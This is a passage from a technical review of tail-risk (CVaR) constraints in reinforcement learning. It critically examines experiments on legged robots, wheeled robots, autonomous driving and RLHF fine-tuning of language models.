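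On the turf, the bandit dropped the α = 0.05 policy, which had succeeded most often, and split its choices almost equally between the other two. Based on their separate success rates, a robot using those two policies in the same proportions would succeed about 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the α = 0.05 policy. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that this happens because the bandit maximises the training reward and so does not select safer policies that earn less. The robot kept the benefit of tail-aware training only where the safer policy also earned more.

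### Earlier robots with adjustable caution

Two studies from 2023 had already put risk-aware walking policies on hardware. Both used tail risk as an objective, with no limit to satisfy.

*Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schneider, Frey and colleagues, 2023) describes a single policy whose caution an operator can change while the robot is walking. A formula called the Wang measure gives more weight to the low or high end of a distributional critic's predictions, depending on the operator's setting. Schneider and colleagues also tried CVaR, but it performed worst of the variants they tested in simulation. They suggest that training was less stable because CVaR ignores part of the distribution.

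They then commanded an ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk up steps at 1.2 metres per second, and counted refusals, failed attempts and successes in 45 tries. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages, which fit eight tries per setting on the lower step and seven on the higher one.

| Setting | 27 cm step: refused, failed, succeeded | 41 cm step: refused, failed, succeeded |
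|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2, 4, 2 | 6, 1, 0 |
| Neutral | 1, 6, 1 | 0, 7, 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 7, 0 |

On the higher step, which the robot never managed to climb, the cautious setting prevented six of seven failed attempts. On the lower step, the robot failed in four of eight tries with the cautious setting, one more failure than with the risk-seeking setting. There were too few tries to rank the settings on that step, but the results don't suggest that more caution made the robot safer there. A hesitant attempt at a step may be more likely to fail than a committed one.

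In *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained a Unitree Aliengo to maximise CVaR at α = 0.5. During training they heavily penalised extreme tilt, joint speed or torque, but on average applied each penalty to only one in 10,000 violations. They reasoned that such rare penalties would barely change the mean but would matter in the tail. However, CVaR at α = 0.5 gives an outcome at most twice the weight it has in the mean, so the rare penalties may explain little of the improvement.

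In simulation, the robot landed successfully 92.7% of the time after walking off a 40 cm platform, compared with 14.4% for a PPO baseline. At 45 cm, the rates were 30.5% and 13.9%. Shi and colleagues also provide video and photographs of the physical robot recovering from a push and from a missed step. These show that the policy works on hardware, but without success rates we can't tell how often it fails or how it compares with other methods.

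### What robots share with the benchmarks

Methods developed on simulated control tasks apply most naturally to robots. The benchmarks are simulated robots, so an episode, an action and a cost mean nearly the same thing on a real one. Many costs are physical quantities with known limits. For example, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) trains a two-legged robot with limits on joint torque, speed and acceleration, and on the force at each foot.

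Simulated experience is also quick to collect. Zeng and Dixit ran 2,048 simulated robots for 30,000 steps each in about 15 minutes. One physical robot, running at 50 steps per second, would have to walk continuously for two weeks to collect as much. Fifteen full-length trials on the turf provide only 20 minutes of experience.

Physical robots can fail in ways that a simulator may omit. On the Go2, a foot caught on a hidden cone, and the body struck the ramp in ways that never occurred on the flat training ground. *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025) lists colliding joints, excessive torque and slipping feet among the safety problems of unconstrained policies on real robots. Such short trials also reveal little about wear, which changes a robot over months.

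Zeng and Dixit measured the robot's velocity with a motion-capture system, a set of cameras that track the body from outside. A robot in a forest or a warehouse has to estimate its velocity with its own sensors, which can drift or fail. If the cost depends on that estimate, a faulty sensor can cause a violation or keep one from being detected.

Training on the physical robot would avoid the simulator's errors, but the robot would then make its mistakes on real hardware. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), which includes experiments with a physical four-legged robot, states that no constrained method had yet guaranteed near-zero violations during learning. It cites a six-legged robot that learned to walk within 20 minutes without falling, thanks to its extra legs, an advantage most robots lack.

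### Average limits measured on hardware

The clearest hardware test of a fixed cost limit applies the limit to the mean cost. As and colleagues trained policies only in simulation using SPiDR, their method of penalising situations in which randomised simulators disagree, then tested them on two robots.

On a Unitree Go1, another four-legged robot, a step has a cost of 1 if any joint is in the outer quarter of its range. These positions can make the legs collide, which can cause a fall or damage the hardware. One reason As and colleagues chose this cost is that the robot measures joint angles directly and reliably. The other machine was a remote-controlled racing car that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena. The cost of hitting an obstacle is the car's kinetic energy, so a fast crash has a higher cost than a light touch.

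Each policy ran ten times on the Go1 and five times on the car. SPiDR kept the average cost within budget on both. Ordinary domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines. The Go1 result was the same with PPO as the underlying algorithm. SPiDR's policy walked about as well as the less cautious policy. On the car it earned more reward, because the less cautious policy drove faster and often overshot the target.

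A simpler remedy, training with a lower budget, did not work on the car. When As and colleagues tried simulated budgets of 7.5 and 0, the car still exceeded the real limit. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that satisfied the constraint. Lower budgets made some of Tetteh and Fleming's simulated runners tail-safe, but those runners were tested only in the simulator in which they had trained.

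Simulation alone can't show how heavy SPiDR's penalty must be, so As and colleagues recommend starting with a large weight and lowering it on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the budget. The first deployment is then safe only if the initial weight is large enough, and later ones rely on real data. The result also concerns only the average. The worst tenth of ten trials is a single trial, so the experiment could not have tested a CVaR limit with any precision.

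The same study tested RAMU, a method based on risk measures, on the Go1. RAMU followed commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. This is weak evidence against risk measures, because RAMU trained in one simulator with fixed physics while SPiDR trained in many. As and colleagues think this difference was the main reason for the falls and suggest combining the two methods.

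Work on legged robots with arms instead reports violations as a share of time. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated 4,096 robots for one episode each, and on average they broke each constraint at most 0.08% of the time. That average is very low, but it doesn't describe the tail, because it would be the same if about three robots broke a limit throughout the episode and the others never did.

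*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports no violation of any hard limit in 5,000 episodes, which were probably simulated, given how many there were. Its softer limits reduced the time with excessive knee torque from 13.9% to 0.006%. The paper notes that violation time measures how often a robot exceeds a limit but not by how much, and that a brief, slight excess carries a different risk from a large, sustained one. An engineer would need the size of each excess to set a useful tail limit on torque.

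### A CVaR limit on a wheeled robot

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a hardware test of a tail constraint. Its method, VIA, limits the CVaR (α = 0.1) of a separate safety cost to 10. Each step within 50 cm of an obstacle adds 1 to this cost, and a distance below 40 cm counts as a collision and ends the episode. The policy also observes how much of its cost threshold remains, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method.

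They trained VIA and six other methods on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in an arena with eight obstacles.

| Method | What it constrains | Collisions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIA | CVaR | 1.7% | 1.52 |
| RCPO | mean | 4.0% | 1.17 |
| TD7 | nothing | 12.0% | not given |
| WCSAC | CVaR, assuming a Gaussian | 12.0% | 1.79 |
| TD3 | nothing | 15.0% | not given |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 24.0% | 3.22 |
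| SAC-Lagrangian | mean | 36.0% | 3.52 |

VIA had the fewest collisions, but the table doesn't show that CVaR constraints are generally better. The other two CVaR methods collided more often than RCPO, which limits only the mean. Better evidence comes from varying α within VIA, where collisions fell from 12% at α = 0.9 to 10% at α = 0.5 and 1.7% at α = 0.1.

He and colleagues then ran the trained policy 500 times on a Clearpath Jackal, a different wheeled robot, in a laboratory that matched the simulated layout. The robot reached its goal in 90% of trials and collided in 8%, or about 40 times. The collision rate was almost five times as high as in simulation, which they attribute to problems of physical deployment such as sensor noise and motor delays. They show a baseline policy driving the real robot too close to an obstacle but give no collision rate for it, so the trials can't establish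 whether VIA kept its advantage over the other methods.

They nevertheless describe the transfer as successful, partly because the share of recorded states that passed a safety check was almost the same in simulation (99.1%) and on the robot (99.2%). For each state, they calculated which actions the policy might take if its sensor readings were slightly wrong, then used a simple model of the robot's motion to check whether a sample of those actions would cause a collision during the next control step. The pass rate is a poor guide to whether safety transferred, because it hardly changed while collisions increased almost fivefold. The check covers only one control step, and the motion model may leave out the errors that caused the crashes.

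VIA also does not quite enforce its stated limit. It raises the Lagrange multiplier when the *mean* cost plus VaR exceeds 10, rather than when the CVaR does. For the 90/10 policy, that sum is exactly 10, so the multiplier would not change, even though the CVaR is 100. In the simulated tests, VIA's mean cost of 1.52 implies only that its CVaR was at most 15.2, so it may or may not have met the limit of 10.

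The collision rate can't show whether the Jackal stayed within the CVaR limit of 10, because the cost counts time spent near obstacles and a crash ends the episode. A robot that drives straight into an obstacle might spend three steps in the danger zone, for a cost of 3, while one that passes slowly and safely might spend 15. Every trial could end in a crash without exceeding the limit, so a designer who cares about collisions would have to add a large cost for each crash.

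He and colleagues ran enough trials to estimate the CVaR directly, since the worst tenth of their 500 trials is 50 trials. They analysed the states recorded in the physical trials, so they probably had the distances needed to calculate it.

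## What has been shown for autonomous driving?

In simulation, cars that account for tail risk often crash less than cars that don't, and a one-tenth-scale model car has shown a similar benefit in physical tests. But most of these systems use CVaR as an objective or to choose between planned manoeuvres, not as a fixed limit that the policy must meet in training. There is also less evidence from settings closer to public roads.

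### Driving in name only

Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, which Gao and colleagues compare to driving, have little in common with it. They have no lanes, traffic lights or right of way, and no other drivers who react to what the robot does. The robot is also given its distance from each hazard directly, while a car has to detect what is around it from sensor data.

*Return Capping* (2025) tests CVaR methods on a task called "Autonomous Vehicle", in which an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid for at most 32 steps. Each road has a small, medium or large cost, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and reaching the goal earns 80. The task tests whether an algorithm can find a route with a good worst case, but it involves no steering, and the costs are drawn at random with fixed probabilities rather than caused by other drivers.

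### Average limits in simulated traffic

Traffic simulators are more realistic, but "risk-aware" driving methods tested in them don't necessarily constrain the tail. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) limits the expected cost of collisions and lane departures, which is an ordinary mean constraint. *CARGO* (2026) does the same for each car in a cooperating group. Its cost includes a term for time to collision, which is how soon two vehicles would hit each other if nothing changed, so the algorithm can learn from near misses as well as crashes.

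Two papers on VLM-Safe-RL show how bad the tail can be under a mean constraint. The method adds CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a written description, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", to PPO-Lagrangian with a mean budget of 25. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) reported that this extra signal made driving safer by warning of collisions in advance. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, September 2026) tested the method again with more episodes and, on the hardest setting, more training runs.

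Both papers used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads and traffic. Its Easy, Medium and Hard settings have progressively denser traffic and larger maps. The table shows the share of episodes that were "catastrophes", meaning their cost exceeded 100, for PPO-Lagrangian without and with CLIP.

| Setting | June: without CLIP, with CLIP | September: without CLIP, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30%, 35% | 14.0%, 32.7% |
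| Medium | 41%, 26% | 26.0%, 28.0% |
| Hard | 33%, 31% | 31.6%, 19.4% |

The June paper found a clear benefit only on Medium, while the September paper found one only on Hard. Random variation between training runs could explain much of this disagreement. In the September paper, two sets of policies trained separately with the same settings differed by 7 to 8 percentage points on each level, and by 11.5 points on the four Hard seeds they shared. The two reported improvements, of 15 and 12 points, are not much larger.

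The June paper also wrongly described its test scenarios as separate from the training scenarios. MetaDrive divides the test seed by the number of scenarios and uses the remainder to choose the scenario. With 10,000 training scenarios, test seed 10,000 therefore becomes scenario 0, which is in the training pool. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge in the later paper that its results provide no evidence about transfer to new scenarios.

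Neither paper's main comparison reports CVaR, but the catastrophe rates put a lower bound on it. In September, at least 14% of episodes had a cost above 100 with either method on every setting. The worst tenth of episodes therefore all had costs above 100, so CVaR at α = 0.1 was more than four times the budget of 25. In four of the six cases, the catastrophes alone pushed the mean above 25, so those policies also violated the mean constraint. As with most of the navigation policies in Safety-Gymnasium, the training algorithm failed to enforce the weaker mean limit, so these results can't show what a tail limit would have added.

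### Why the warning signal did not warn

VLM-Safe-RL uses CLIP in two ways. It adds a small reward when the image matches descriptions of good driving, and it changes the Lagrange multiplier λ when the image matches descriptions of danger. The multiplier moves in the direction of

(mean cost − 25) + 0.01 × (mean danger score − 0.5)

The danger score is between 0 and 1, so the second term is at most 0.005. The first term was typically about 15, which is 3,000 times that maximum. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated the updates without the CLIP term, λ changed by at most 0.00036 in any run.

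The formula averages the danger score over many episodes, which removes the order of events. The multiplier therefore gets the same signal whether the score rises before a crash or after it, so a larger weight would not have solved the problem.

The danger scores don't seem to rise before a crash. The June paper showed one episode in which the score rose several steps before contact. The September paper checked for such a rise in 360 episodes on a simulated racing track, looking between 1 and 40 steps ahead. In all 96 comparisons, the scores were lower on average before contact than at other times. The September paper did not run this check in MetaDrive.

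The benefit on Hard may come partly from driving less. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes there had no cost but little reward, compared with 5.2% without it. The problem was more obvious on the racing track, where no policy completed any of the seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. Average cost there closely followed the distance driven, so a low cost mostly meant that the car had not gone far.

### CVaR at a simulated intersection

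In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) use CVaR directly to train a system, RUDC, to cross an intersection without traffic lights. RUDC maximises the average of the worst quarter of predicted returns (α = 0.25), so CVaR is an objective on reward and there is no cost budget. Five critics predict the returns, and their disagreement shows how uncertain the policy's decision is.

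A safety filter then checks each action. It calculates a margin h, which is positive while the car is far enough from an obstacle, and changes the action as little as possible to satisfy

next h ≥ (1 − k) × current h

where k is between 0 and 1. A positive margin can then shrink but never become negative, provided that the filter predicts the next position correctly.

Li and colleagues tested the system with ordinary traffic and on left turns through traffic that was 50% denser. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision or traffic violation. The last column gives the share of dense-traffic episodes in which the car got stuck.

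| Method | Violations, ordinary traffic | Violations, dense traffic | Stuck, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no safety constraint | 21.1% | 35.3% | 3.3% |
| SAC with five critics | 15.2% | 28.5% | 4.5% |
| Lagrangian, mean constraint | 12.4% | 23.1% | 9.4% |
| USL, best rival by success rate | 11.5% | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| RUDC without the filter | 10.1% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| Fixed filter | 4.6% | 3.4% | 88.1% |
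| Full RUDC | 4.5% | 7.9% | 5.8% |

Even without the filter, RUDC had fewer violations than SAC with or without the five critics, and it rarely got stuck. CVaR probably explains part of the difference, because violations increased when Li and colleagues raised α to 1 in the full system, which turns the objective back into the mean. At α = 0.1, the car treated normal traffic as dangerous and froze.

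The filter then removed about half of the remaining violations. It works well only because RUDC relaxes it when the critics are confident. The fixed version left the car stuck in most episodes, while RUDC's version adds some slack whenever uncertainty is below its 95th percentile. The price is that the margin can now become negative, since the condition becomes

next h ≥ (1 − k) × current h − slack

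RUDC therefore no longer has the formal guarantee that makes such filters attractive. In ordinary traffic, about one crossing in 22 still ended in a violation, even though the surrounding cars followed a simple model that made them yield to avoid collisions.

### Choosing between manoeuvres

Other systems apply tail risk to a plan while the car is driving. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, start from a planner that uses camera images to propose 64 possible paths. For each path, RiSE-Drive imagines four ways in which the next few seconds could unfold, predicts how well each would turn out, and picks the path with the highest score:

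score = ½ × mean + ½ × CVaR − 0.1 × spread between the four futures

CVaR here covers the worst fifth of outcomes. With only four futures, that is just the worst one, so the estimate of the tail is rather coarse. RiSE-Drive learns these predictions from examples, not through reinforcement learning. It also sets no limit on the risk of the chosen path, so it still picks a path when all 64 are dangerous.

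On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, RiSE-Drive raised the original planner's overall score from 93.1 to 94.2 and its score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 98.9 to 99.5. But other vehicles in this test follow their recorded paths regardless of what the car does. In HUGSIM, where the car's actions affect what it sees next, the average driving score rose from 35.7 to 39.5, but the car still completed only about half of its route on average.

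CVaR seems to account for little of this gain. Zhao and colleagues started with a simplified system and added one part at a time. Adding the risk-sensitive ranking, which includes both CVaR and the penalty for spread, raised the NAVSIM score from 93.9 to 94.2. This was about an eighth of the total improvement, and the share was similar on a harder version of the benchmark. Most of the improvement came from predicting the consequences of each path in more detail.

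Three other methods use CVaR in planning or control in different ways:

- *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) minimises the CVaR of safety-distance violations across sampled futures, as a cautious substitute for a chance constraint. To save time, it checks only ten moments in each future, so it could miss a brief violation between them.
- *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) calculates a separate CVaR for each driving rule when a simulated car merges onto a highway. The rules cover the distance needed to avoid a collision, braking by the car behind, and a three-second gap. Each has its own tail fraction, so a designer can treat a possible collision more cautiously than a short gap.
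- *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) puts a CVaR constraint in a safety filter. The constraint applies to the loss at the next step, and its limit is a variable that measures how much risk the filter accepts at that moment.

The last of these is the closest to a tail constraint, but it limits the risk at each step rather than the CVaR of a whole trip. A long drive has thousands of steps, so a small accepted risk at each one can add up to a large risk for the trip.

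### A real car at one-tenth scale

In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale, remote-controlled car on real ground instead of in a simulator. The car learned to drive as fast as possible around an outdoor figure-eight course with no traffic. It measured its own motion and used GPS to find the next checkpoints.

RACER maximises the CVaR of reward. Its main setting covers the worst 10% (α = 0.1), which Stachowicz and Levine write as 0.9. Like Li and colleagues, they train several critics, but they combine the predictions before calculating CVaR, which makes the policy more cautious when the critics disagree.

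Suppose a safe run returns 100 and a crash returns 0. Four of five critics predict no crash, and the fifth predicts a 50% chance of one. If RACER calculated a CVaR for each critic and averaged them, the result would be 80. RACER instead combines the predictions first, which gives a 10% chance of a crash, so the worst tenth of outcomes are all crashes and the CVaR is 0. One critic's high crash estimate is enough to make the policy avoid the action. Early in training, when the critics have little data and their predictions often differ, this makes the car less likely to try unfamiliar manoeuvres at speed.

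RACER also starts with a low speed limit and raises it only as the critics predict with more confidence that driving faster is safe. Over about 20 minutes of training, the car had two failures, both below 2 metres per second. A car trained with SAC had four, two of them above that speed. By the end, RACER's car reached 3.32 metres per second (about 12 km/h), compared with 2.92 for the SAC car.

The difference between two failures and four is too small to show much. The simulated version of the experiment is more convincing because it averages five training runs for each method. The table gives the number of failures during training, mainly rollovers, and the final speed in metres per second.

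| Method | Flat ground | Bumpy ground |
|---|---|---|
| RACER | 69; 6.8 | 100; 4.6 |
| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108; 6.9 | 152; 4.7 |
| RACER without critic uncertainty | 122; 6.1 | 165; 4.6 |
| SAC with a Lagrangian limit on failures | 273; 5.9 | 315; 4.2 |
| WCSAC | 253; 2.3 | 445; 3.9 |
| SAC | 287; 5.9 | 363; 4.2 |

RACER failed about a quarter as often as SAC and drove faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that with fewer crashes in the data, the critics can predict ordinary driving more accurately. WCSAC, which also uses CVaR, did much worse. They report that WCSAC's Gaussian critic made training unstable, so the result depends on how the algorithm estimates the tail as well as on the use of CVaR.

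These experiments count failures during learning, which most work on tail constraints ignores. But RACER has no cost budget, and Stachowicz and Levine say they are not trying to provide a true safety constraint that a full-sized autonomous car would need. Two rollovers during learning are acceptable for a model car but not for a car with passengers.

### Cars that carry passengers

None of the vehicles in these studies carried passengers on a public road, and none of the studies links a tail constraint to a commercial fleet. Commercial fleets have collected far more driving data than any experiment. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in the United States, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*,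 November 2026).

According to the same Fortune article, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, 2026, after several entered a section closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Fortune also reported that after the ban, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars were still running on city streets a week later.

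These two facts are compatible, because a system can have a low average crash rate and still make rare, serious mistakes. But neither fact supports or refutes tail constraints. Both describe the whole system, including its sensors, maps and operating rules, and the training method can't be inferred from a crash rate.

### The curse of rarity

Even a fleet with a lot of driving data has trouble learning from dangerous events, because they are so rare that most of the data contain little information about them. *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) calls this problem the "curse of rarity".

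If a serious crash happens once in 100,000 trips, a batch of 1,000 trips would include one only about 1% of the time, so about 99 out of 100 training updates would have no crash data. A tail constraint at α = 0.1 does little to help, because the worst tenth of 100,000 trips is 10,000 trips, and only one of them includes a serious crash. If that crash has a cost of 500, it adds only 0.05 to the CVaR. It would need a cost of 250,000 to use up a budget of 25 by itself.

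A designer could choose a much smaller α, but an algorithm would then need millions of trips to estimate the tail. The alternative is to make dangerous events more common. *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) does this by training the simulated drivers around the car under test, not the car itself. With uneventful moments removed from the training data, these drivers learn when a dangerous manoeuvre is most likely to expose a weakness. Statistical weights then correct for the unusually high number of dangerous situations, as in the sampler of Greenberg and colleagues.

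Feng and colleagues used the method to test a real autonomous vehicle on closed tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. They report that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. That speed could make it practical to measure a very small tail, but the method evaluates a finished vehicle and does not train one to meet a limit. It also reveals only dangers that its simulated drivers can create, and aggressive drivers alone would not produce a freeway closed for construction.

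## How have tail constraints been applied to language models?

A chatbot may answer billions of queries, so even a failure that occurs once in a million responses is a serious risk, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. Researchers have therefore adapted several tail measures to language models. But most of the resulting methods reduce tail risk without holding it to a fixed limit, and they estimate harm with a trained network, whereas a simulator counts it exactly.

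### A response as an episode

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, describe text generation as a Markov decision process. Its parts correspond to those of a robot task:

| Simulated robot | Language model |
|---|---|
| starting position | prompt |
| situation at each step | prompt and the text written so far |
| action | next token (a word or part of a word) |
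| episode | one complete response |
| count of unsafe steps | cost model's score for the whole response |

Text generation is simpler than robotics in two respects. Each new state is the previous text plus the token the model picked, so for a given prompt, all the randomness comes from the model's own choices. The score also arrives only at the end, so the policy has no accumulated cost to track while generating.

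The scores come from human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and a network called the reward model learns a score r for each response so that

P(people prefer the first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 points to 95%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise its scores. To keep the text fluent and to discourage the model from exploiting mistakes in the scores, the usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the same model before this stage of training:

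G = r − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to y, and β is the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence.

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) adds a separate cost model trained on judgments of harm. The cost model gives each response a score, c, which is positive if it classifies the response as unsafe. Safe RLHF maximises the average of G subject to the mean constraint E[c] ≤ d, adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training.

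A mean constraint is even weaker for language models than for robots because scores can be negative, so limiting the mean doesn't limit CVaR. If 90% of responses score −10 and the rest score 90, the mean is 0 and the CVaR is 90. If the safe responses score −100 instead, the rest can score 900 with the same mean. Very safe responses to ordinary questions can offset dangerous responses to other questions.

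A variant called HC-RLHF requires more confidence that the mean constraint holds. According to Chittepu and colleagues, it adds a screening stage that computes an upper confidence bound on the mean cost from held-out data. Suppose the limit is −10 and the measured mean is −10.5 with a standard error of 1. The policy meets the ordinary constraint but fails screening at 95% confidence, because the upper bound is about −8.9. The screening guards against an unlucky sample, but it still limits the mean cost.

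### One prompt or all prompts?

A robot's CVaR is normally calculated over all its starting positions together. For a language model, the two natural choices are pooled and per-prompt CVaR. Pooled CVaR takes the worst tenth of responses across all prompts. Per-prompt CVaR takes the worst tenth of responses to each prompt, then averages the results across prompts.

Suppose a harmful response gets a harm score of 100 and any other response gets 0. Chatbot A always responds harmfully to hostile prompts, which make up 10% of all prompts, and never to other prompts. Chatbot B responds harmfully 10% of the time, regardless of the prompt. At α = 0.1, both have a pooled CVaR of 100. But the average per-prompt CVaR is 100 for B and 10 for A, because 90% of prompts contribute 0 to A's average.

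At the same α, the average per-prompt CVaR never exceeds the pooled CVaR, because the pooled tail can come entirely from the worst prompts. A pooled limit is therefore stricter overall. The per-prompt version is better at detecting harmful answers to innocent questions, but for A it equals the plain mean. Averaging a robot's state-wise CVaRs causes the same problem.

Neither version protects people who use a rare prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 always leads to a harmful response and the others never do, the pooled CVaR is 1 and the per-prompt average is 0.1. A separate limit for every prompt would prevent this, but an algorithm would need many responses to each prompt to estimate that prompt's tail.

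### Training on the worst-scoring responses

RA-RLHF, a method from Chaudhary and colleagues, generates a batch of responses to different prompts and updates the model using only the lowest-scoring ones. It adapts the schedule of Greenberg and colleagues, starting with the whole batch and gradually shrinking the selection. With α = 0.2 and a batch of 100, it would end up using 20 responses. It also starts from a model already trained on positive or harmless text.

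RA-RLHF mixes prompts in each batch and takes the tail across the whole batch, so the selected responses tend to be those that follow the most hostile prompts. Its update also only approximates the CVaR gradient. Tamar and colleagues showed that this gradient requires VaR as its baseline, but RA-RLHF uses PPO, whose baseline is a critic's prediction of the score.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested RA-RLHF on GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and two others were to continue online text without toxicity. The table gives the average score on the most negative or toxic prompts. Higher scores are better.

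| Task | GPT-2 | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Toxicity, Jigsaw comments | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

RA-RLHF did best on all three tasks. Its advantage is less certain for film reviews, where scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 between the three training runs of each method. On GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the film review score rose from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run.

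These are averages over the worst *prompts*, so they don't show how bad the worst responses were. A model could improve its typical answer to hostile prompts and still occasionally produce a very bad answer. The film task is also a poor proxy for safety. In one prompt, a reviewer calls the film awful and its plot stupid, and the text breaks off after "The acting". RA-RLHF continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which scored high for sentiment but makes no sense as a review.

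### Choosing the tail level after training

RA-RLHF needs a separately trained model for each α. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead make α an input, so that an operator can choose how cautious the model should be each time it runs. They maximise the per-prompt CVaR, averaged over prompts and over values of α, using the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev in its version for rewards:

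CVaR_α(G) = max over v of { v − E[max(0, v − G)] / α }

The tail is now the *lowest* fraction α of outcomes. A second network learns to predict the threshold v for each prompt and α, much as a quantile critic learns its quantiles. Because it learns from many prompts, it doesn't need hundreds of responses to each one.

The policy update treats all responses above the threshold v alike. With v = 5 and α = 0.1, responses with G = 6 and G = 60 both count as 5, while one with G = 4 counts as −5. G includes the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a harmless response can also fall into the tail if it is much more likely under the new model than under the reference model.

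To let α affect the text, Liu and colleagues add five small sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, which determine how tokens influence one another. A small network uses α to set the mixture of the five sets. On Pythia-70M, the 70-million-parameter model used in the main tests, this increases the number of parameters by about 1%. Stating the desired α in the prompt controlled the model less well, even after training.

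Training used α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and testing used the levels in between. On a task based on Safe RLHF, the score is the negative of the cost model's output, averaged over the worst responses. A higher score means safer responses, and the original model scored −2.83 on the worst 20%.

| Training | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF, α = 0.9 only | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
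| RA-RLHF, α = 0.1 only | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| α as an input | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| RA-RLHF, one model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |

Training on a small tail clearly helped. But the model trained only at α = 0.1 was as good as the adjustable one at every level, given a standard deviation of about 0.2 across five runs. It also beat the α = 0.9 model on the worst 80%, a measure close to the overall average. An operator would therefore gain nothing on this task by choosing a less cautious setting. This may be because the score measures only harm, so a loss of helpfulness would not affect it. An adjustable α was more useful on film reviews, where the adjustable model scored 0.90 on the worst 80% and the model trained at α = 0.1 scored 0.79, although results varied widely between runs.

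Liu and colleagues also ran the method on models with 2.8 and 8 billion parameters, where it again performed about as well as separate models for each level. They acknowledge that they had no human evaluation and offer no rule for choosing α. They also warn that someone could misuse the control to make a model less cautious, and recommend restricting it to a tested range in areas such as medicine.

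The smallest α used in training was 0.1. A failure that occurs once in a million responses would hardly affect a tail that large, as with serious car crashes.

### Comparing costs with a reference model

RAD, the method of Chittepu and colleagues that compares whole cost distributions, is the closest of these methods to a tail constraint. With Q_ref and Q_new as the cost quantiles of the reference model and the new model, it requires

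∫ max(0, Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u)) du ≥ κ, from u = 0 to u = 1

Here κ is the minimum total improvement, and deteriorations count as zero. Suppose the costs of the lowest-cost half of responses fall by 4 points each. The total improvement is 0.5 × 4 = 2, which satisfies the constraint for any κ up to 2. If the costs of the worst 1% rise by 1,000 points at the same time, the total is still 2, although the mean cost rises by 8 points and the CVaR at α = 0.1 rises by 100.

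Weighting the formula so that only the worst tenth counts gives RAD's CVaR version, but the same problem then arises within the tail. With κ = 10, as in RAD's experiments, if nine of the ten worst percentiles improve by 12 points and the last gets worse by 1,000, the weighted total is 10.8 and the constraint holds, even though CVaR rises by about 89.

Chittepu and colleagues prove a guarantee that takes this into account. For any spectral risk measure ρ with the same weights,

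ρ(new) ≤ ρ(reference) − κ + total deterioration

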